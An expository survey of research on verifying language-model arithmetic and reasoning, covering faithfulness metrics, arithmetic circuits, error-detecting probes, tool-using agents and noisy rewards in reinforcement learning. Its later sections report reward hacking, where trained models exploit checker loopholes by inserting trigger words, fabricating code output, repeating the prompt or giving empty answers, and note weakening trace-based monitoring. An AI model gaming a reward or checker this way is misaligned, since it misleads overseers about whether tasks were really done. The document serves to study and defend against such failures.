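A false step can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a measure that picks this up. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. The margin is the score of the right answer's token minus the highest score of any other token. The team corrupts one step of a trace, deletes the steps after it, and calculates

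drop = (margin with the clean trace − margin with the corrupted trace) / |margin with the clean trace| × 100.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75. A drop of 100 means that the right answer has lost its lead, and a drop above 100 means that a wrong token is ahead. If the margin rises from 4 to 6, the drop is −50, so the false step has increased the right answer's lead. Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by a constant for the model, which they say makes different models comparable, but the constant cancels out because it divides both the top and bottom of the fraction.

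Ye and colleagues tested three older open models on 100 problems per task. On GSM8K, a typical corruption changed "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". The average drop was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On a logic task with true-or-false answers, Gemma answered 99% of problems correctly, but its average drop was −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's written steps on this task only justified an answer it had reached without them. The other two models had positive drops of 84.3 and 20.6 on the logic task. The 84.3 is listed as Llama's in the paper's text but as DeepSeek's in its tables.

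The GSM8K figures probably overstate how much the models depended on the corrupted step. The clean trace is complete, while the corrupted one stops at the false line, so the drop also includes the effect of losing every later step. One of those steps normally contains the final number, and Liu found that small models copy it. Comparing the corrupted trace with a correct one cut off at the same line would isolate the effect of the false step.

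The team also kept only problems that the models answered correctly, to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. Pan and Pan examined this restriction. If models depend more on their steps when they solve a problem than when they fail, the reported drops are higher than the average over all problems, but nobody can calculate by how much without data on the wrong answers. It is also uncertain whether the filter worked as described, because the tables include a drop of 12.5 for Gemma on a bracket-matching task where its accuracy was 0.0%.

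On GSM8K, the measure uses only the first token of the answer. For remainders, it should use the later tokens too, because some models write one digit per token, which gives 46 and 41 the same first token.

### Sub-answers before the model writes them

If a model works out the intermediate values before it writes any steps, the steps could be a report written afterwards. Kudo and colleagues (2026) concluded that models instead derive sub-answers only while writing them. Their evidence came largely from probes, which are small classifiers used to predict a value from a network's internal activity. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) re-tested the claim on Qwen2.5-7B, using small problems such as b = 2 + 1, a = 2 + b.

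Probes can mislead. A probe may seem to find the sub-answer b when it is only picking up traces of the two digits in the question that determine b. When the model had to answer directly, a probe at the last token of the prompt read b correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing all of the network's activity at that position left the answer unchanged, so the model wasn't using anything there.

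Merin therefore swapped activity between pairs of problems. For example, b = 2 + 1, a = 2 + b and b = 3 + 1, a = 1 + b both have the answer 5. Suppose Merin copies the activity from the second problem into the first, after the equation for b and before the answer. If the model carries b forward as a separate value, it should then add the second problem's 4 to the first problem's 2 and answer 6 instead of 5.

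When the model had to answer directly, this happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Swapping the activity at the digit that differed between the two problems produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method can detect a value that the model uses. Qwen evidently didn't carry the sub-answer on its own past its equation, which fits the claim by Kudo and colleagues.

Merin then swapped between pairs with different answers to test whether the model was carrying the final answer instead. The swap produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. Merin had decided beforehand that 10% would count as evidence that the model was carrying the answer and less than 2% as evidence that it wasn't, so a weak early version of the answer remains possible. When the model wrote out its steps, the tests couldn't establish whether b existed before it wrote them. The swaps also used only problems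 that the model had answered correctly, so the same doubt about selection applies.

Other networks do compute values that they never write. Merin trained five small transformers to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table and add a third number modulo 23. All five computed the combined value eight tokens before the answer, without writing it. Replacing that value changed the answer to match the new value 60 to 98 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. When asked for the capital of the country that contains a given city, Qwen2.5-7B also relied on the country without naming it. Whether a model needs to write a step therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

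### Arithmetic with no written steps

Recent large models can do a fair amount of mathematics without writing out any steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately. It got 51% right when irrelevant text such as "1 2 3 …" came before the answer.

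The filler is unrelated to the problem, so the extra tokens themselves must help, perhaps by giving the network more room to compute. Written steps may improve a model's score partly for the same reason. A lower score after the steps are deleted therefore doesn't prove that the model used their content. Changing a residue is a better test because it changes the content of the steps without changing the amount of text.

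Models' ability to solve problems without written steps is growing more slowly than their ability to solve them with written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the first ability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. That length has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the measure does not capture reasoning alone. In an earlier measurement on easy mathematics problems, Redwood Research used Opus 4.5 to estimate how long people would need, which adds some uncertainty to the result.

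The edit test works poorly on small problems. If a model can answer ((58·45 + 30)·6 + 17) mod 97 at once, it doesn't need line 2, and an answer that stays at 46 after the edit doesn't show how the model handles a chain of forty operations. The examiner should first ask for the answer alone, then lengthen the chain until the model usually fails without steps, to reach problems where the steps could matter.

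Reading the trace may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's traces are less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond traces.

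## Finding arithmetic errors inside the network

If a model answers 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 with only "5", an examiner can see that the answer is wrong but has no steps to read. Even a full trace has gaps. A line such as "58·45 = 2,610" doesn't show how the model got 2,610. If the model's weights are available, researchers can look for the missing calculation inside the network. A language model is a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). For every token, it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer updates these numbers, and the model predicts the next token from the final values.

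Researchers often start by training a probe, the kind of small classifier that Merin used, to read one fact from the model's activations, such as the hundreds digit of a sum. A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use that fact, so a stronger test is to copy activations from one problem into another and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

### How models add

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One route estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel route works out the last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

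The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. The case shows that asking a model how it did a sum is a poor way to find out. It doesn't show that models ignore steps they write before answering.

Finding the last digit is itself modular arithmetic, since the last digit is the residue modulo 10. Llama-3.1-8B uses several residues at once, according to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by an interpretability company of its research for *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The model represents a number as positions on a set of circles, one for each modulus. On the circles for 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 17 sits at 1, 2, 7 and 17 respectively. To add 6 and 8, the model adds on each circle separately:

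- modulo 2: 0 + 0 = 0
- modulo 5: 1 + 3 = 4
- modulo 10: 6 + 8 = 14 ≡ 4

Together with the mod-100 circle, these positions identify 14. The mod-100 circle could in principle do this alone, but 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together on it, so the small circles probably help to separate them. When the researchers switched off two neurons that handle odd and even sums, the model gave more weight to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

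Llama uses the same method for questions about the calendar. Asked which month is six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of adding modulo 12. The researchers tested this by copying activations from layer 18 of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the month question or that sum plus 100, which they can't fully explain. It never gave a month. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, perform most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary additions from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

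The copying experiment can also locate an error in a step that the model never writes out. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. When Llama got month questions like this one wrong, the copied activations still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the addition was right and the mistake came in converting the sum to a month, which can't be seen from the answer alone.

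The decimal circles don't help much with that reduction, because a sum that ends in 4 can leave any remainder modulo 7. For example, 4, 14, 24, 34, 44, 54 and 64 leave 4, 0, 3, 6, 2, 5 and 1, respectively. The model therefore has to work out the whole sum before it can reduce it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12 and needed no reduction, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened the base-10 features the model already had.

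Some of the best-known research on modular addition studies small networks trained only on that task. They learn circles that fit their modulus and can compute a residue in one step. These results transfer poorly to language models such as Llama, which learned numbers from text written in decimal and reuses one addition method for many tasks. Llama arranges the weekdays in a circle when it reads them, but it does not appear to add around that circle. The team could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition at layer 18.

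In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. The paper is about ordinary addition, and "modular" in its title means built from modules. In one example, the model was adding 347 + 231 = 578, and the team replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answered 573. With Llama 3 8B, replacing a group changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. With the 70B version, it did so in 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These sums involved no carrying, so each digit was independent of the others. The team says that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

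Baeumel and colleagues also describe work by Nikankin's team, who argue that models have no coherent algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. These accounts overlap, since the last-digit route, the mod-10 circle and the units group all compute the same quantity, and a neuron that responds only to odd sums could count as a heuristic or as part of the mod-2 circle. But they are based on different models and different ways of choosing neurons. The digit groups include about 60% of the relevant neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the neurons that respond to a digit may matter little to the answer.

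### Probes that flag a wrong sum

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether a probe can detect a wrong sum before the model writes it. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, additions of two three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000, and read the activations at the equals sign. One probe predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct hundreds digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers. If the two predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. A single probe trained to classify the answer as right or wrong also worked, and the best detectors reached about 95% accuracy.

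A probe might have learned to add the two numbers itself, in which case it would not show anything about the model's own calculation. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5. Probes there could read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum did not work, so the sum probes were not simply adding the digits. They cautiously conclude that the later layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct answer, which the model sometimes fails to use.

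The detector's 95% accuracy was measured on a set in which half the sums were wrong, but this model normally gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. If the detector is right 95% of the time on correct and incorrect sums alike, then in 10,000 sums it would flag 99 of the roughly 104 errors, but also 495 of the 9,896 correct sums. Five out of six warnings would be false alarms.

Some of the remainder checks described earlier would miss most of these errors. The model made 3,329 errors in 319,972 sums, and only 537 of those errors had a wrong units digit. The other 84% were off by a multiple of 10, so a check modulo 2, 5 or 10 would have missed them all. A model that finds the last digit separately would probably make errors like these. The pattern may also arise because Gemma writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds.

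Sun and colleagues then tested detectors on GSM8K word problems that need only addition, telling the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on these steps were right 80% to 90% of the time. Detectors trained only on bare sums did nearly as well, at about 85%. When the model wrote its steps in ordinary prose, the best detector was right 72% of the time.

Finally, when a detector flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and had the model recompute it. Out of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the 22 right ones. With a more forceful message that the step was definitely wrong, the model corrected only 16 and spoiled one correct step.

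The paper's introduction gives this result as up to 11% of the wrong steps corrected, but that percentage covers only the wrong steps that the detector flagged. About half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the detector apparently missed some 160 errors, and the corrections come to about 6% of all the wrong steps. Missing that many would also put the detector's accuracy nearer 73% than 85%. Detecting an error this way is far easier than getting the model to fix it. Sending each equation to a calculator would have corrected all 178 flagged errors.

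### Why a model can add correctly and still miss an error

Researchers can skip the probe and ask the model whether a finished solution is correct, but small models have trouble judging this even when they can do the sum. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem, a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the beginning of a verdict for the model to complete with a word like "valid" or "invalid". The team put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence or in both. The models had to reject these solutions and accept the correct versions.

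With one wrong number, success ranged from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its mathematics version. When the equation and the final sentence both gave the same wrong answer, 16, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded only 12.4% of the time, and the other models also had great difficulty. Yet all four models could compute 5 + 8 correctly every time.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. These "consistency heads", in the lower and middle layers, compare the digits in the equation with the digits in the final sentence. When the team replaced the activations of six of them with activations from a prompt where the two numbers differed, the model became much better at rejecting solutions that gave the same wrong number in both places.

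The models calculate the correct sum, but too late to use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the digits. To test this explanation, the team took activations from layer 22, where the sum is available, and added them to layer 1. Success on solutions with two matching errors rose by around 81% (presumably percentage points, since the team describes the gap as effectively closed).

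A small model that judges modular traces may fail in the same way. In "81 ≡ 5 (mod 7), so the answer is 5", the two 5s match, so a judge that relies on matching would accept the line, although the correct remainder is 4. Having the judge write its own remainder for 81 before its verdict should help, because the early layers can then compare the 4 in the text with the 5.

### Checking the whole computation

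Researchers at Meta tried to recognise errors from the overall pattern of the calculation, without looking for any particular number. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes their method, which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They replace part of every layer with a "transcoder", a trained substitute that does roughly the same job but expresses it through a small number of active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
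2. For each written step, a program builds a graph showing which input tokens and features influenced the next token, and how strongly.
3. The program summarises the graph in a set of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier trained on labelled steps uses these numbers to judge whether the step is right.

The arithmetic problems used addition, subtraction and multiplication of single-digit numbers. The team kept a step only if a program and a larger language model gave it the same label, and they discarded everything after the first error in a trace. They also used GSM8K problems and true-or-false logic expressions.

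The table gives the results as AUROC scores. Each score is the percent chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50. The last row shows the best of the simpler methods, which needs no training and uses only the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
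|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Logic | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| All three | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| None (next-token scores) | 76.5 | 62.6 |

A classifier trained on one kind of problem and tested on another did worse than the method that needs no training. Training on all three kinds removed most of this weakness, but the developer has to know in advance which kinds of problem the model will be given.

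A classifier with a score of 92.5 can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier also has to flag 37.1% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of 120 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, it has to flag 79.6% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

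Some signs of an error appear before the model writes the step. The arithmetic score was 86.0 when the team built the graph from the last token of the previous step, and on GSM8K the choice of position made no real difference. Position may also explain why ordinary probes scored only about 54 on arithmetic in this study, which is close to guessing. These probes used activations averaged over the whole step, whereas Sun and colleagues read activations at the equals sign, just before the answer, though they also used another model and a balanced set.

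The graphs can also suggest what went wrong. When asked to compute 7·((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the team found a strongly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it added the second 7 before multiplying and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. The team presents these two selected examples as a proof of concept.

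### Small models, open weights and rare errors

Researchers built all of these error detectors on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The digit groups are the only mechanism they also tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, where replacing them changed the answer much less often. Larger models may spread the calculation over more neurons or do it differently. Strong models also make few arithmetic errors, so there are few examples to train a detector on. Even Llama-3.1-8B got only 1.2% of its arithmetic steps wrong, so the Meta team needed more than 155,000 steps to collect about 1,900 errors.

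Outsiders can't read the activations of a commercial model, so only its developer can use these methods on it. The Meta team also had to train a transcoder for each layer of the model, and they say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier.

None of the detectors has been shown to work on modular reduction. Sun and colleagues covered addition and subtraction, and their detectors need a fixed position to read from, such as an equals sign. They got good results with numbers of up to five digits, but only after training new probes on that wider range. Models can fail suddenly on numbers longer than those they trained on, so a detector may not work at lengths it wasn't trained on.

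An examiner with an open model could build a probe for modular arithmetic fairly easily, because an oracle can supply the true residue for every training example. The probe would read the activations just before the model writes its answer, and the examiner would test it on moduli left out of its training and compare its accuracy with the guess rate. A second probe, for the sum or product before reduction, would help separate errors in the arithmetic from errors in the reduction. Probing is only worth doing when the model answers without written steps. If the model writes "118 ≡ 25 (mod 97)", a program can divide 118 by 97 and find the mistake with no false alarms.

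## Using a checker inside an agent or as a training reward

A program that detects false lines such as "118 ≡ 25 (mod 97)" can prompt a model to redo a calculation, choose the next step of a solution from several candidates, or supply the reward in training. A checker that works well for one of these uses can do harm in another, because its mistakes have different consequences in each.

### An agent that checks its own work

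An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a calculator or an equation solver, and acts on the results. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested what happens when a tool returns a wrong result. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory, and told them to use the tools instead of calculating by hand. In the tampered trials, a hidden program replaced the result of one tool call with a false value.

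One problem asked for 84·86 + 16 modulo 19. The value is 7,240 = 19·381 + 1, so the answer is 1, but the tool returned 0. Sonnet met this fault under four conditions:

- With no checking step, it answered 0.
- With a compulsory second look, it first submitted 0. The program then asked it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer. Sonnet worked out that 19·381 = 7,239, rejected the 0, ran the tool again, got 1 and submitted 1.
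- With an optional reviewer (a fresh copy of the model that sees only the problem and the disputed result), it wrote that the sum was 7,240 and that 7,240 leaves 0. It never called the reviewer, and answered 0.
- With an optional tool that checks a result by a different method, it answered 0 without using the tool.

The error was easy to find. 84 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 19, and 86 leaves 10, so the problem reduces to 8·10 + 16 = 96 = 19·5 + 1. Haiku still made errors in the same three conditions on all four modular problems in the set, and Sonnet did so on two of them.

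The table gives the results for all the tampered trials. The last three columns combine both models and count any kind of check, including a repeated calculation.

| Condition | Haiku right | Sonnet right | Trials with a check | Right after a check | Right without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% | 81.5% | – | – | – |
| Compulsory second look | 100% | 100% | 50 of 55 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
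| Optional reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 37 of 54 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 17 |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 41 of 55 | 39 of 41 | 6 of 14 |

The models usually skipped the optional checkers. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the other checking tool in 19 of 55. Most of the checks in the table were calculations that the models repeated without being told to. Of the 21 wrong answers under the two optional conditions, 19 came from trials with no check at all.

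This doesn't prove that the optional checkers would do as well as the second look if the models had to use them. The models chose when to check, and may have checked mainly when the false value looked odd. The prompt for the second look also mentioned tool use, which is a hint about where the fault might be.

The perfect score probably overstates the benefit of the second look for other reasons too. The hidden program tampered with at most one call in each trial, so a model that ran the same call again received the true value. That happened in 11 of the 55 trials with a second look, but a tool with a permanent fault would have returned 0 again. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also note that the models could solve these problems without the tool, so the same prompt may help less when a model needs the tool. With only 31 problems, Sonnet's improvement from 81.5% to 100% amounts to five answers,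 which could be due to chance.

When nobody had tampered with the tools, each model distrusted a correct result on the second look in only 1 of 31 trials, and neither lost a right answer because of it.

### A checker that guides each step

A checker can also catch errors during a solution, before they spread. In the modulo-11 experiment by Gai and colleagues, a network with about 2.5 million parameters proposed 16 candidates for each step, and an oracle tested them against the true chain. If one matched, the program added it and moved on. If all 16 failed, the program removed the previous step, banned it and tried that position again.

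With this help, accuracy on 20-step problems stayed high even when the network had trained only on short chains.

Having an oracle choose among 16 candidates at each step helps so much because only one of them has to be right. Suppose each candidate is right half the time, independently of the others. Without the oracle, a network that writes one candidate per step gets all 20 steps right less than once in a million attempts. With 16 candidates, at least one is right 99.998% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁶), so the guided network completes all 20 steps 99.97% of the time.

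The backtracking probably contributed nothing. Each problem has exactly one valid chain, and the oracle never accepts a wrong step. So if the program follows the rules Gai and colleagues describe, every step it removes and bans is correct. Backtracking is useful with a checker that makes mistakes, because the program can undo a wrong step that the checker accepted.

Such a checker's false acceptances cost far more than its false rejections. If a share q of the candidates is right and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, then

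probability that an accepted step is right = q / (q + (1 − q)·f).

If half of the candidate steps are right (q = 0.5) and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones (f = 0.01), an accepted step is right with probability 99.0%, and the chance of 20 right steps in a row is 82%. With f = 0.05, that chance falls to 38%. A checker that accepts no wrong steps but rejects half of the right ones accepts a quarter of all candidates. With 16 candidates per step, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁶ = 99.0%, so the chance of completing 20 steps is again 82%. Rejecting half of the right steps therefore lowers the chance of success here about as much as accepting 1% of the wrong ones.

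Search needs the checker every time someone uses the model, so it would be convenient to train the network to do without it. Gai and colleagues tried this on other tasks, bracket matching and a box-pushing puzzle. They trained a network on transcripts of guided searches by a network of the same size. The trained network performed worse than the guided one, and more transcripts, longer training and different mixtures of data didn't close the gap. Larger networks did much better, and in some settings outperformed the guided one.

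Gai and colleagues explain this in terms of what a network can compute. A search program can find out whether a path connects two points in a graph using only simple local checks, such as whether two points are directly joined. They prove that a network of fixed depth that writes only a short chain can't do this for every graph, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The proof doesn't cover longer chains, which is consistent with the result modulo 11.

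For modular arithmetic itself, guided search is useful mainly as an experiment or as a way to produce training traces, because a program that can verify every step of these problems can also solve them.

### When the checker supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with rewards above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem if all its answers earn the same reward.

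A right answer earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, where r and f are again the checker's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the average reward is (1 − p)(1 − r) + p·f. Subtracting this from each of the two rewards shows that

- right answers are above the average by p·(1 − f − r)
- wrong answers are below it by (1 − p)·(1 − f − r)

Both expressions contain the same factor, J = 1 − f − r, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that ignores the answer has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones.

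Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how p changes during training:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything to the right of the minus sign except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and a smaller J only makes that slower. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. The equation also shows that a model that never gets a problem right (p = 1) can't learn it this way, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

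A checker that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones has J = 0.88. On the 500 responses that Cai and colleagues examined, the language-model judge had a J of at most 0.04, no matter how many of those responses were right. By this measure, the judge is almost useless as a reward.

The equation describes training without a time limit. In practice training stops, and by then a model trained with a noisy checker may still score lower than one trained with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad's experiment, models trained with J = 0.3 ended at 14.6 when the checker's errors were mostly false acceptances and 16.0 when they were mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 with a perfect checker. The effect of noise also depends on the model. In another study in their survey, a Qwen model still learned well when 40% of the rewards were reversed (J = 0.2), while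 Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% (J = 0.4).

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The derivation of J assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Real checkers usually accept certain kinds of wrong answer consistently, and a model in training can learn to produce those kinds.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimals from Reasoning Gym, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. They built errors into an exact checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers per problem. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt, as judged by the exact checker.

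| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
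| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as J predicts, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower with random rejections. The rule against the LaTeX bracket did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to leave the bracket out. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

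False acceptances that follow a pattern were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, so the models had nothing more to learn from the rewards and training reached a plateau. By then f had risen to almost 1 and J had fallen to almost 0, but measuring J before training would not have predicted the plateau.

J can't explain the result for "python". A checker that only adds acceptances never rejects a right answer, so r = 0 and J = 1 − f, which is never negative. The equation therefore rules out unlearning, but both models ended up far worse than they started.

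For example, suppose that 5 of 100 answers contain Python code and a wrong, made-up result, and that the other 95 are ordinary attempts, of which 20 are right. The checker accepts the 5 and the 20. It has accepted 5 of the 80 wrong answers, so f is about 6% and J is 0.94, which looks excellent. But an answer with code earns a reward every time, while an ordinary attempt earns one about 21% of the time, so training favours code. Once every answer contains code, they all pass, and nothing pushes the model back towards the right result.

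In the experiment, the models trained on "python" wrote code and made up its output. For the sum above, one gave −33.054. The models trained on "Certainly" started with that word and then mostly added correctly, so they plateaued instead of collapsing.

Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements explain most of the difference. The first is how often answers contain the trigger before training. The second, which they call conditional advantage, is how much better or worse than average those answers are, according to the exact checker. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. The table shows four examples, and its last column gives the average reward that an exact checker would have given at the end of training.

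| Trigger | Answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was so rare that the model stopped producing it before the false reward could reinforce it.

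A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. When Egashira and colleagues halved a checker's tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse. This was probably because the rewards now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

If a checker accepts the correct residue anywhere in the response, a model can pass every problem modulo 7 by writing "0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6". Few responses would contain that list before training, so the checker might look nearly perfect in a test, but training could then make the model write the list every time. Comparing only a single boxed integer with the correct residue closes this loophole.

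### How often this happens with real checkers

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, so their experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Gupta and Joshi describe two cases in which models found a weakness in a language-model judge that no one had planted. In one, the judge accepted responses that consisted of a stock opening, and about 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In the other, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers.

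A judge that scores better on a fixed test can still be exploited during training. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise right answers. Among answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, it found more of the right ones than the untrained version did (62% against 49%) and was more precise. But it worked less well as part of a training reward. Combining rules with the untrained judge raised average accuracy on six benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with rules alone, and took about a quarter more training time. With the specially trained judge, accuracy was 55.6%, and the model being trained had begun to exploit the judge.

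*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides a counterexample from computer code. It uses MBPP, a set of small programming problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass those tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with about a hundred additional tests per problem. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but the two versions' scores on new problems differed by 0.20 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

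According to Zhang, training selected errors the models were already making and did not teach them new ones. False acceptances were about as common at the first step as at the 400th. Unlike a trigger word such as "python", which works on every problem, a wrong program that passes the weak tests for one problem usually earns no reward on the next. The study covers small models and short training runs, so a stronger model might still find a general exploit.

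### Rewarding the steps

Rewarding a model for the right answer also rewards invalid arguments that happen to reach it. Mang and colleagues, who classified those arguments, tried to remove them by rewarding the steps instead. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each of about 9,000 problems, with criteria such as whether a solution checks the conditions of a theorem and whether each step follows from the last. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 with the rubric, and used its scores as the reward.

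A rubric for 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 might give four points for a justified way of reducing the power, three for carrying it out correctly, and three for a conclusion that follows from the work. It should not require the solution to use the cycle length of 6. Mang and colleagues also told Gemini to write rubrics that accept any valid method.

Mang and colleagues compared a model trained on rubric scores with the model described earlier, which was trained on answers. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the rubric-trained model solved 62.6% of the problems with steps that Gemini accepted, compared with 26.7% for the answer-trained model. Across the four problem sets, solutions that gave a right answer without deriving it fell from 175 to 50. Solutions with harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed working.

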